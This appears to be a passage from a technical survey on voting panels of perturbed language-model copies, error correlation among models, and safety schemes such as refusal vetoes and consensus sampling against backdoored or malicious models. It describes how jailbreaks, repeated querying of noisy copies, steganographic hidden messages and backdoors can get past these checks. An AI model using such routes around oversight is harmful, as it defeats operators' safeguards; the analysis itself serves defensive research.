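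A second comparison used 5,000 draws for each method, with the original code and data, on four models and all seven tasks. Of the 28 results, 22 showed no statistically significant difference. Output biases did better on three mathematics results and worse on two ROCStories results and one USPTO result. The two kinds of noise therefore work about equally well, and using output biases takes fewer resources because all the copies share one set of weights.

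The USPTO gains also call for caution because always predicting the most common reaction class would give 31.9% accuracy, and both kinds of panel scored exactly that on all three Qwen models in the second comparison. OLMo's panels did better, but Dufour and colleagues found that part of its output-bias panel's advantage came from predicting the most common class more often.

The difference between the methods was larger with image classifiers. The experiments used DINOv3, a large pretrained vision network, on two collections of images that differ from the training images. Adding noise to the network's weights improved accuracy on the hardest group of images by at most one point, while adding random biases to the class scores improved it by five to six. Most of the larger gain came from correcting how often the classifier predicted each class, which a simple formula could also do.

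### Why weight noise acts like noise on the output

Dufour and colleagues explain the similarity with a first-order approximation. Write ℓ(x; θ) for the logits that a model with weights θ computes after the text x. If the noise σε is small, then

ℓ(x; θ + σε) ≈ ℓ(x; θ) + σJ(x)ε

Here J(x) is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each logit changes with each weight. The formula shows that small noise anywhere in the network adds an amount to the logits. This is why noise on a single block can have most of the effect of noise on all blocks.

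To check the approximation, they gave OLMo and its perturbed copies the same fixed text and found the positions where the noise changed the most likely token. At σ = 0.001, the approximation correctly predicted the new token at 89.7% of these positions. Its accuracy fell to 75.9% at 0.002 and 47.2% at 0.004, so it is less reliable for the stronger noise that RandOpt also uses. The check doesn't cover free generation, where one different token can change everything after it.

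The two kinds of noise still differ under this approximation, because the shift J(x)ε depends on the text so far, whereas an output bias is the same everywhere. The panels' scores agree closely, which is better evidence that this difference matters little for accuracy.

### Diversity, selection and voting

RandOpt selects good copies of a model from a set of randomly perturbed ones, then takes a vote over their varied answers. Self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes a vote over ordinary samples without selecting among them. A single answer depends on one chain of reasoning, and a mistake at any step can make it wrong. Sampled chains make mistakes in different places, so their wrong answers tend to differ, while correct chains reach the same answer.

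For OLMo, self-consistency is within three points of the largest weight-noise panel on six of the seven tasks. Gan and Isola had reported a much weaker result for self-consistency, with 66.8% on Countdown compared with 92.1% in Dufour and colleagues' test. Sampling temperature may explain part of the difference. Dufour and colleagues fixed it at 0.7, and report that the best temperature for each task would have added up to 4.0 points for OLMo and up to 16.9 for weaker models.

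Selecting the best copies adds little for a model as strong as OLMo. On 200 new Countdown questions, the original model scored 67.7%, random copies averaged 69.4% and selected copies averaged 69.7%. A vote among 50 selected copies scored above 90% on the full test. A single copy fails about 30% of the time, but on most questions the copies' errors are scattered enough for the vote to remove them.

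*Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Yang and Kasneci, 2026) found the same pattern in a wider test of 25 combinations of model and task. The original models averaged 41.9% accuracy, the best single copy 43.5% and the vote of 50 copies 56.3%. Choosing the best copy gained 1.6 points, and voting gained another 12.8. Single copies also got some questions wrong that the original model had right, and the vote removed many of these errors.

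Selection is more useful when the model is weak for its task, because removing the worst sources before voting helps when most samples are poor. In the second comparison by Dufour and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 24.9% on Countdown with self-consistency, 33.2% with weight noise and 40.4% with output biases. On MBPP, self-consistency lowered the accuracy of the smallest Qwen model from 27.0% to 11.8%, while the selected panels kept it at 27% to 29%.

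Self-consistency can't use this kind of selection because it draws new randomness for every token and question, so doing well on the scoring questions doesn't make a sample more likely to do well on the next one. A perturbed copy keeps the same noise across questions, so its score gives some information about how accurate its later answers will be.

Keeping the same noise from one token to the next can also cause errors. Dufour and colleagues give an example in which a model must write token A and then token B, and is slightly more likely to pick the right token each time. With fresh noise at each step, AB is the most common result, at 36%. With the same noise at both steps, a copy whose noise favours A tends to write A twice. AA and BB each occur 40% of the time and AB only 20%, so a vote over many copies gets the answer wrong.

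On a reasoning task with a strong model, self-consistency can therefore provide most of the benefit without labelled examples or a search. RandOpt or output biases are worth trying when the model's samples are unreliable and the operator has examples to score the copies on.

### Cheaper searches and overrated copies

*Modular Norm RandOpt* (Yoshihara and Hamade, 2026) reduces the number of draws by giving each part of the network its own noise level, based on the part's type and how sensitive the output is to it. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, 100 of these draws did as well as 300 ordinary ones on Countdown. On GSM8K, 25 did better than 300 ordinary ones, even when all 25 copies voted without selection against the best 25 of the 300. With OLMo, the method gained 0.3 points on Countdown and lost 0.5 on GSM8K.

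They also measured the share of ten selected copies that answered each GSM8K question correctly, which estimates one minus the failure share. The new noise reduced the number of questions that no copy answered correctly and increased the number that five to nine copies did. This shift accounted for 85% of the gain in the vote's accuracy. The quality of the best single copies would have explained a reduction of less than half in the number of draws, but they observed a twelvefold reduction.

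Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid generating 50 answers per question by merging good copies into a single model. Simple averaging mostly cancels the random changes to the weights, but a weighted combination that favours compatible changes averaged 50.0% accuracy, compared with 41.9% for the original models and 56.3% for the vote. They also found that the weight changes of high-scoring copies shared a reproducible structure in all 25 cases. So Gan and Isola may be right that useful solutions lie close to the trained weights, even if a vote can achieve similar gains without such solutions.

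In *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) looked for one good perturbed copy instead of a group of copies that vote. Their method fits a statistical model to the scores of the copies tried so far and uses it to choose the next weight change. With 200 trials, it usually found a copy at least as good as the best of 1,000 randomly perturbed ones.

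The more effective search also overfit the 200 examples used to score the copies. On GSM8K, the best copies' scores on these examples rose from about 80% to 88%, while their accuracy on new questions stayed near 68%. On MATH-500, the search raised the smallest model's score on the scoring examples from 37.0% to 44.6% but lowered its test accuracy from 30.7% to 28.6%. Scoring on 1,000 examples instead of 200 improved the GSM8K results by about two points.

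Luck explains most of the best copy's gain on the examples used to select it. If a copy is right two-thirds of the time, its measured accuracy on 200 questions has a standard error of up to 3.3 points, so the luckiest of several thousand equally good copies could score ten points above its true accuracy. Dufour and colleagues found a similar gap on Countdown, where the best copy gained 11 points on the selection examples but only 2.4 on new questions.

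### What selection for accuracy leaves unchecked

None of these experiments measured whether the selected copies still refuse harmful requests. They scored and tested the copies on tasks such as mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, so a copy could lose much of its safety training without scoring lower. *The Rogue Scalpel* and other studies of single copies found that random perturbations can weaken refusals at levels that barely affect general ability.

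Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, give a mathematical reason why selection might miss such damage. Suppose that, for small weight changes δ, the task score changes by a·δ, where a is the direction that improves the task fastest. The best of N random draws then moves along a by about

σ‖a‖√(2 ln N)

so a larger search finds better copies. Along any direction b at right angles to a, the selected copy moves as far as an unselected one would, typically by about σ‖b‖. If b affects refusals, selecting for accuracy makes the damage neither more nor less likely. The authors found that this approximation worked at a noise level of about 0.0001 on a small Qwen model, a tenth or less of RandOpt's, so it is only a rough guide here. They also warn that behaviour on other tasks is hard to guarantee.

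If a overlaps with a direction that weakens refusals, selection will favour copies with weaker refusals. If the scores were exact, the best 50 of 5,000 copies would lie on average 2.7 standard deviations along a. A correlation of 0.2 between the two directions would then shift the selected copies by an average of about half a standard deviation towards weaker refusals. Voting cannot cancel a shift that most of the copies share. This overlap is plausible because part of RandOpt's gain comes from formatting, and the steering vector that Xiong and colleagues built to produce JSON answers also made jailbreaks more successful.

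Output biases could affect refusals more directly. At the noise level used for OLMo, a typical draw changes the odds between any two tokens by a factor of about 17. Suppose the original model is 100 times as likely to open with an apology as with "Sure". If only these two openings compete, about 5% of copies would choose "Sure". These copies are a small minority before selection, but the vote is less safe if they happen to do well on the scoring examples.

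The same reasoning suggests that small noise will rarely stop a jailbreak. If an attack has already made "Sure" the more likely opening, noise that is equally likely to raise or lower its lead will leave it ahead in more than half of the copies. This applies to output biases, and to weight noise where the first-order approximation is good. Voting can improve long calculations because many different chains of reasoning lead to the right number, but a refusal often depends on the first few tokens. The tiny gain on ROCStories, where the whole answer is five letters, is consistent with voting helping less when the outcome depends on only a few tokens. RESTA, by contrast, used noise strong enough to disrupt the attack text.

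An operator could add harmful requests and known jailbreaks to the scoring examples. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar step for their merged model. They already test the model on separate examples before accepting a change, and would extend this test to protect abilities outside the target task.

A small safety set would still miss most rare failures. Even if one of its 200 prompts exposes a flaw, that prompt changes the copy's score by only half a percentage point, far less than chance variation. A certificate for noise on the weights doesn't help either, because it covers changes to the weights, not to the prompt. The operator would need a separate, larger test of the finished panel that measures how often the majority vote fails.

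## Whether the voters make the same mistakes

A vote removes the errors that only a minority of voters make on a given input, so its value depends on how much the voters' errors overlap. Researchers have measured this overlap for programs written by different people, for models from different companies and for repeated samples of one model. Perturbed copies have almost as much in common as repeated samples do, since they are all one trained model with small disturbances added.

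### Separately written programs

The classic test is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working alone, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar echoes, checks 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

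Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. Two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected if they had failed independently at their measured rates. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the students had made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases because a computer stores numbers with limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, covered only one of the two possible angles, zero and 180 degrees. One program failed 231 times because of this and another 37 times, but the first failed whenever the second did. The common faults appeared in programs from both universities, as one would expect if some inputs are hard for everybody, as Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes.

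Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and three former students disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote them as blaming casual programming, inadequate testing and a problem too small to allow diverse solutions. The critics pointed to their own study of six programs in six languages, which found only one identical pair among 82 faults.

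Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because unrelated faults in different parts of two programs can cause failures on the same input. The UCLA team had not published failure rates or tested for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs for independence and also rejected it. The critics could still be right that stricter methods reduce common failures, but nobody had done a controlled comparison to show it.

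Voting still worked well. Over a million cases, a single program failed about 700 times on average and a three-program vote failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely high reliability that life-critical systems need.

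N-version programming was expensive when people had to write every version. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes renewed experiments with the method. But voting among the versions improves reliability less if the models that write them make similar mistakes.

### Language models from different companies

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, and a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Chance would produce some agreement because each question has only three wrong options, but much less than 87% when several models fail.

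At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if 15 models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure is therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively know the answers and that no vote can extract them.

They also conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. But the 15 models averaged 74.6%, and the vote scored about ten points higher. For a panel of perturbed copies of similar quality, the average member is the more relevant comparison, though the operator could also use the unperturbed model.

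Models agreed most with others of similar ability, not with others from the same company. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, resembled Gemini 3.1 Pro more than it resembled Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found the same when nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or leaves it open. The three pairs with the most strongly correlated errors each paired models from different companies.

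### The effective number of votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* takes its measure of independence from survey statistics. For each judge, write 1 for every item it gets wrong and 0 for every item it gets right. The correlation φ between two such lists is 0 if the judges' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. For k judges with an average correlation of φ, the effective number of votes is

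k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

The formula is based on how much the panel's share of wrong votes varies from item to item. Correlated errors increase this variance, and the effective number is the size of an independent panel that would have the same variance. For the nine judges, φ was 0.391, so the effective number was 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18.

| Error correlation | 5 votes | 9 votes | 51 votes | Unlimited votes |
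|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | 51 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

However many votes an operator adds, the effective number cannot exceed 1/φ.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member. In a simulation, a panel of independent judges with the same accuracy was right on about 94%. On two similar tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and in about half of those verdicts they saw a contradiction where there was none. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

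The right answer to each item is whatever most of 100 human annotators chose, and some items are ambiguous, so a judge may be marked wrong for a reasonable minority answer. But even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the effective number rose only to 2.67.

The effective number of votes describes the variance of a tally but does not determine how often the majority is wrong. Suppose three voters each err half the time, and no two voters' errors are correlated. The formula then gives three effective votes, but the majority's error rate still depends on how all three voters' errors are related. If they are fully independent, the majority is wrong 50% of the time. If the number of wrong voters is always even (zero or two), the majority is wrong 75% of the time, and if it is always odd (one or three), the majority is wrong 25% of the time.

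### Questions that every model gets wrong

Josef Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that, with three or more models, the error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the models fail together. That joint failure rate limits a vote's accuracy, because a vote must return an answer that some member gave. If all the models are wrong on the same 5% of questions, no vote can be right on more than 95%.

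Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition maths problems, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%, so the observed rate was about 2.5 times as high. The prediction was accurate for pairs of models but fell further below the observed rate as Chen added models. This would happen if every model gets the same few questions wrong, because such questions have little effect on the correlation between any two models but account for most of the shared failures in a large group. With only 17 such failures, the 5.2% rate is uncertain, and its 95% interval is 3.0% to 8.1%.

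Multiple-choice tests can hide these failures. For each of 130 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. When Chen removed the options and used a panel of five models to grade the free-form answers, every model failed on the same 10 of 79 questions. Some of the difference is presumably luck, since a model that doesn't know an answer can still guess the right letter.

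### Choosing models that differ

Diversity may still be useful despite these results. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose models that fail on different questions without first testing them on those questions. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much more two models' responses shrink when compressed together than when compressed separately. Responses that share patterns of wording and structure shrink more when compressed together. They then removed the part of this measure that the responses' length and mix of characters would explain.

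Pairs of models that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Tieman and Markou also scored all 501,942 possible groups of five models and took the 200 most diverse. Under majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. They gave 72.4 correct answers, compared with 71.6. The remaining questions had no majority. The gain is modest but useful, since it required no extra votes or labelled questions.

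Chen obtained a similar result by comparing votes among three different models of similar accuracy with votes among three samples from the best one. The different models did better by an average of 2.7 points. This gain depended on the models being similarly accurate. Across all 455 trios from a pool of 15 models with mixed abilities, the vote was on average two to ten points less accurate than the trio's best member, depending on the test.

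The size of these gains makes sense from a formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use for two models that check the same claims. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each wrongly accept 20% of false claims. Lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 17% and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 8.0%. A checker that is more independent but slightly less accurate may therefore bring no benefit.

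Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations, the first averaged over pairs of models from the same family and the second over pairs from different families. These figures come from one of their two methods of reading a model's verdict from its hidden activations. With that method, pairing across families lowered the rate of shared wrong acceptances from 9.8% to 8.9%, but with the other it raised the rate from 8.4% to 8.9%. Errors read from activations were also at least as correlated between models as errors in the written verdicts, at 0.28 and 0.25. So different models seem to share mistakes in how they represent a claim, as well as in how they phrase the answer.

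A learned weighting can sometimes use differences between models that a plain vote ignores. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), Douven collected probability forecasts from 15 models and fitted a simple statistical formula to 160 past questions. On 94 later questions, the formula's forecasts were more accurate than those of any individual model and than simple averages. The formula could weight some models more than others. Such weights could also be learned for a fixed panel of perturbed copies, but not for copies generated afresh at random each time, because no copy recurs.

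### Repeated samples of one model

Samples from one model are more like perturbed copies than different models are. In Chen's comparison, the errors of samples from the best model had a correlation of 0.80, and those of different models 0.42. By the formula, even an unlimited number of those samples is equivalent to 1.25 independent votes, compared with 2.4 for an unlimited number of models that differ as much as Chen's did.

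The correlation has a direct link to the failure share p(x). If μ is the average failure share, two samples or two freshly drawn copies have an error correlation of

Var(p(x))/(μ(1 − μ))

A correlation of 0.80 means most failure shares lie close to 0 or 1. With the beta distribution used earlier and a 15% average failure rate, a majority vote of unlimited size would still fail on about 14.7% of questions.

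Voting can help much more on other tasks. OLMo's accuracy on Countdown rose from 67% to 92% with ordinary samples, which would hardly be possible if its errors overlapped that much. The overlap therefore depends heavily on the task, so a correlation measured on one task cannot be assumed to hold for the same model on others.

A vote can also help an operator decide which answers to trust. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues had 50 samples of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answer multiplication questions without showing their work. Raising the number of votes an answer needed increased the share of returned answers that were right from 61% to 88%, but reduced the number of answers returned. Voting did not improve accuracy over all the questions.

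### Why perturbed copies should overlap more

Separately trained models often learn from similar data and so acquire some of the same misconceptions. Perturbed copies of one model inherit all its misconceptions, including those that other models don't share. A yes-or-no vote can correct a misconception only if the noise undoes it in more than half of the copies.

For a short decision such as whether to refuse, small noise roughly adds a random amount to the lead that one option has over the other. Suppose the lead without noise varies between prompts with a standard deviation three times that of the noise. The leads of two copies on the same prompt then have a correlation of 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9, because nine tenths of the variance comes from the model they share. Separate models would have different leads even without noise, and those leads would be correlated only to the extent that they reflect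 common training.

More noise makes the copies less alike, but it also produces new errors. A 2019 study by Stanislav Fort, Huiyi Hu and Balaji Lakshminarayanan shows this trade-off for image classifiers. They compared deep ensembles, which are groups of networks trained separately from different random starting weights, with variants sampled around a single trained network. They made the variants in several ways, including random steps in weight space, Gaussian noise fitted to the weights, and dropout. For each pair of networks, they measured how often the two gave different labels, relative to their error rate.

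The separately trained networks disagreed more than the local variants at the same accuracy. Taking larger steps from the trained weights increased disagreement but reduced accuracy. Distance in weight space was a poor guide to diversity because networks with quite different weights could still make nearly the same predictions. Random steps in weight space resemble Gan and Isola's method for language models, whose trained weights also sit in a broad region of similar performance.

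There is some evidence that sharing weights has this effect in language models too. In *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models*, Chakrabarti and Balachundhar (2025) ran several parallel streams through one small Qwen model, giving each stream its own short set of trained inputs and small weight changes. In standard parallel designs, the similarity between the streams' activations stayed close to 1, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical in direction). They added a training penalty that made the streams less similar.

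Scores on six tests of made-up or misleading answers rose by an average of 14.6% when each test used its best number of streams. That percentage measures the rise in scores, although the paper calls it a reduction in hallucinations. The largest rise was from about 0.40 to 0.50, which means errors fell by about a sixth. The best number of streams was between two and eight, while recall of facts was mostly best with one. The streams combine their activations instead of voting, and their differences come from training, so the result is little evidence about the effects of random noise. It does suggest that an operator who wants diverse copies may have to create the diversity deliberately.

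Weight-perturbed copies might make different mistakes because they specialise to some extent, as Gan and Isola found, and because small differences between them can grow over a long calculation. But in Dufour and colleagues' tests, panels of such copies were about as accurate as ordinary samples from the unchanged model on most tasks. If weight noise made errors much more independent than sampling does, the perturbed panels should have been clearly more accurate.

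### How to measure the overlap directly

No published study appears to have compared the correlation between errors of noisy or steered copies of a language model with that of separate models. The closest direct evidence comes from two studies. Gu and colleagues found that prompts which fail under noise at one layer often fail at many others, and Yoshihara and Hamade counted how many copies solve each maths question. Neither study compared its results with separately trained models.

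An experiment to fill this gap would need several groups of voters with similar average accuracy. Some groups would be copies of one model, each with a different kind of perturbation: noise on the weights, noise on the embeddings or activations, or different steering vectors. The comparison groups would be ordinary samples from the unchanged model, models that differ only in their training seed, and models from other developers. Matching accuracy matters because a group with fewer errors can have fewer shared failures even if its errors are more strongly correlated.

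All the groups would answer the same maths questions, plain harmful requests, jailbreaks that work on the original model, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The researchers would choose the noise level using prompts outside this test set. They would also need jailbreaks developed against the noisy copies, because prompts that break only the original model would make the copies look more independent than they are.

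A thousand prompts should be enough to estimate a correlation for common errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* used that many items and estimated the effective number of votes with a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31. With 100 copies per prompt, each kind of perturbation would require 100,000 answers, as many as Korznikov and colleagues generated for each model. The groups of separately trained models could be much smaller, since even a few models provide many pairs to compare.

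The researchers should publish every copy's answer to every prompt, including which wrong answer it gave. People would have to check a sample of the judge's labels, because a judge that misreads one type of response will mark many copies wrong at once and make their errors look more closely related than they are. Repeating the test at several noise levels would show whether the copies' errors become more independent before the copies become much less accurate or stop refusing harmful requests.

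## Vetoes, abstention and disagreement as alternatives to the majority

Under majority voting, a majority of the copies must fail before the system either answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. This equal treatment makes sense on a maths test, where one wrong answer is about as bad as another. When a harmful answer could do serious damage, an operator may accept many needless refusals to prevent one harmful answer, and can then let any single copy veto an answer.

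### Counting the same five votes differently

Suppose an operator runs five copies of a model, each with its own noise, and tests them on three harmful prompts and one harmless prompt. Of all possible copies, 20% comply with the first harmful prompt, 80% with the second and 100% with the third, while 5% refuse the harmless prompt. The table shows how often the system gets each prompt wrong under four rules.

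| Rule | Answers harmful prompt (20% of copies comply) | Answers harmful prompt (80% comply) | Answers harmful prompt (all comply) | Refuses harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 5.8% | 94% | 100% | 0.12% |
| Refuse if two copies refuse | 0.67% | 74% | 100% | 2.3% |
| Refuse if any copy refuses | 0.03% | 33% | 100% | 23% |
| Comply if any copy complies | 67% | 99.97% | 100% | under 0.001% |

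A veto almost eliminates harmful answers to the first prompt, but it also makes the system refuse nearly a quarter of harmless requests, because any one of the five copies can block a request. The last rule is a poor choice for an operator, but it models an attacker who can send a prompt to one noisy copy at a time until one complies.

Whether a veto is worth the extra refusals depends on how common harmful prompts are. If one prompt in 100 is harmful, moving from a majority to the two-refusal rule prevents about five harmful answers per 10,000 prompts and adds about 210 needless refusals, or 41 for each harmful answer prevented. Going on to a full veto prevents less than one more harmful answer and adds about 2,000 more needless refusals, or about 3,150 for each harmful answer prevented. An operator who considers a harmful answer 100 times as bad as a needless refusal should therefore choose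 the two-refusal rule.

These refusal rates assume that every harmless prompt makes 5% of copies refuse. If one harmless prompt in 20 instead makes every copy refuse and the others make none refuse, all four rules refuse 5% of harmless prompts, so the veto adds no refusals. But shared errors also make a veto less useful. If one harmful prompt in five makes every copy comply and the rest make none comply, all four rules answer 20% of harmful prompts. A veto never answers more harmful prompts than a single copy would, whereas a majority can answer twice as many.

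A larger panel makes a veto stricter. With 20 copies, the system answers only about 1% of the time when given a harmful prompt that 80% of copies comply with, but it also refuses 64% of harmless prompts. When every copy complies with a harmful prompt, neither a different rule nor a larger panel helps, because there are no refusals to count.

### Consensus sampling

A veto also needs a judge that can tell whether an answer is harmful. A judge can't detect some harms by inspecting the answer, such as a security flaw hidden in long code or a secret message encoded in an ordinary-looking text or image (steganography). *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, November 2025) proposes a method that compares the probabilities several models assign to an answer, without inspecting the answer itself.

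The operator has k models, assumes that at least s of them are safe without knowing which, and sets a maximum number of rounds R. Each prompt then goes through the following steps:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write an answer.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models would have written exactly that answer.
3. Return the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these values, divided by the average of all k.
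4. If the answer is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

For example, suppose there are three models, two of them assumed safe. If they assign an answer probabilities of 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012, the two smallest average 0.0105 and all three average 0.011, so the program returns the answer 95% of the time. If the probabilities are 0.00001, 0.00002 and 0.03, it returns the answer only 0.15% of the time. An answer that only one model is likely to give is therefore unlikely to be returned, even if it is brilliant. Kalai and colleagues accept this because that one model could be malicious.

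Let U be any set of unsafe answers. The guarantee is

P(the system returns an answer in U) ≤ R × (average probability of U under the s safest models)

The proof starts from the probability that a round produces and accepts a given answer, which equals the average of the s smallest probabilities the models assign to that answer. This cannot exceed the average over any group of s models, including the s safest. Summing over the unsafe answers and the R rounds gives the bound. If the two safe models each have a one-in-a-million chance of hiding a flaw in a program, the risk over ten rounds is at most one in 100,000, whatever the third model does. The bound holds for every possible set U, so nobody has to define U in advance.

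The method abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R after R rounds, where Z is the sum, over all answers, of the average of the s smallest probabilities the models assign to that answer. Z is large when the models tend to give the same answers with similar probabilities, which Kalai and colleagues call overlap. For three models of which two are safe, they show that an overlap of 0.2 between the safe ones keeps the probability of abstention below 0.9^R. That is 35% for ten rounds and 0.5% for 50, but the bound on risk is five times as loose with 50 rounds as with ten. They prove that no other method can improve on this trade-off between abstention and worst-case risk.

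Some familiar voting rules are special cases of consensus sampling. Suppose five copies use greedy decoding and choose only between refusing and complying, so each assigns probability 1 to one option and 0 to the other. If s is 3, the program can return an option only if at least three copies chose it, which is a majority vote that may abstain. If s is 1, all five must agree, so any copy can block either option.

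### Why similar copies gain little from the guarantee

The guarantee requires at least s models that are very unlikely to answer a given prompt unsafely. Perturbed copies meet this requirement when different copies fail on different prompts, so that most are safe on any one prompt, but a majority vote already works well in that case. If a jailbreak makes every copy write a phishing email 90% of the time, the safest three copies have an average risk of 0.9, and the guarantee provides no useful assurance.

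If the copies are identical, the two averages in step 3 are always equal, so the program accepts the first answer every time and the system behaves exactly like a single copy. Near-identical copies overlap so well that the method rarely abstains, but they overlap because they behave alike, including when they fail.

Kalai and colleagues expect models trained by different groups or methods to fail more independently, but such models can have almost no overlap on long texts. Even different punctuation habits can add up over a long answer, so the system may abstain nearly every time. Overlap is easier to obtain for short or tightly specified answers, such as a chemical formula. For longer answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest steering all the models towards the style of one small, trusted model.

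They also consider the method better suited to stopping backdoors than jailbreaks. A backdoor is a hidden trigger planted in a model, and an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s of the models, whereas some jailbreaks work on many models at once. If the original model contains a backdoor, using perturbed copies of it gives no protection against that backdoor unless the noise happens to disable it.

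Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images from three sources, all based on Janus-Pro-7B. Two generated ordinary pictures, and the third hid a 20-digit card number in its pictures. Picking a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 trials, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. The researchers describe the test as a sanity check. The two ordinary sources had identical probabilities, and the third gave all its probability to its own picture, which made it easy to detect.

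### Replacing abstention with an answer

In December 2025, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* proposed reliable consensus sampling, which always returns an answer. If all R rounds fail, the program enters a "trace phase". It keeps the rejected answers that came closest to acceptance, up to s of them. For each, it adds up the n − s largest of the n models' probabilities, and it returns the answer with the highest total.

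The risk bound gains a second term, (1 − Z)^R × ρ, where ρ is the probability that the trace phase returns an unsafe answer. The paper treats this term as negligible because it shrinks as R grows. But if the models barely overlap and Z is 0.001, the process still ends in the trace phase 99% of the time with R = 9 rounds, so the bound puts almost no limit on the risk.

The final choice in the trace phase can also favour a malicious model. If R is no larger than s, every rejected answer remains eligible, and an answer to which a single model assigns a probability of 1 can have the highest total. In the Janus image test with two rounds, this rule would return a picture with a hidden number about 22% of the time, in cases where the original method would have abstained.

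The extension's own experiments used simulated unsafe models. Their "safe rate" is the share of all queries that end with an answer from a safe model, so an abstention lowers it as much as an answer from an unsafe model does. The last column of the table is what remains after subtracting safe answers and abstentions.

| Setting | Method | Answer from a safe model | Abstains | Answer from an unsafe model |
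|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half the models unsafe | Original | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
| | Extension | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Unsafe models collude | Original | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| | Extension | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

The extension is more useful than the original, and a larger share of its answers come from safe models. But it also returns about twice as many answers from unsafe models, because it answers in cases where the original would abstain. The paper presents the extension as safer as well as more useful, but the original is safer for an operator who can accept abstentions.

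### Disagreement as a sign of a wrong answer

Consensus sampling uses disagreement between models to decide whether to answer. An operator can also keep the majority answer and use disagreement to estimate how far to trust it. An answer that wins 6–4 is more likely to be wrong than one that wins 10–0.

Liu and colleagues use disagreement among the copies to detect hallucinations, and they count any wrong majority answer as a hallucination. They measure disagreement by the entropy of the answers, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of copies that give each answer. With natural logarithms, a unanimous vote has an entropy of 0, a 6–4 split 0.67, and ten answers spread evenly over five options 1.61. The system flags a question when the entropy exceeds a threshold.

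They compared ten answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5 with ten sampled at the same temperature from copies with noisy activations. The table shows the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 50% and perfect detection 100%. Each cell gives the figure without noise, then the figure with it.

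| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | Commonsense (CSQA) | Trivia (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 51.4 → 57.1 | 59.0 → 61.7 | 68.7 → 69.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76.5 → 82.7 | 70.7 → 72.8 | 77.4 → 78.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 65.9 → 72.5 | 75.1 → 76.6 | 82.0 → 82.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.9 → 78.5 | 76.5 → 79.6 | 75.9 → 77.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 71.6 → 76.1 | 70.6 → 71.6 | 74.0 → 75.1 |
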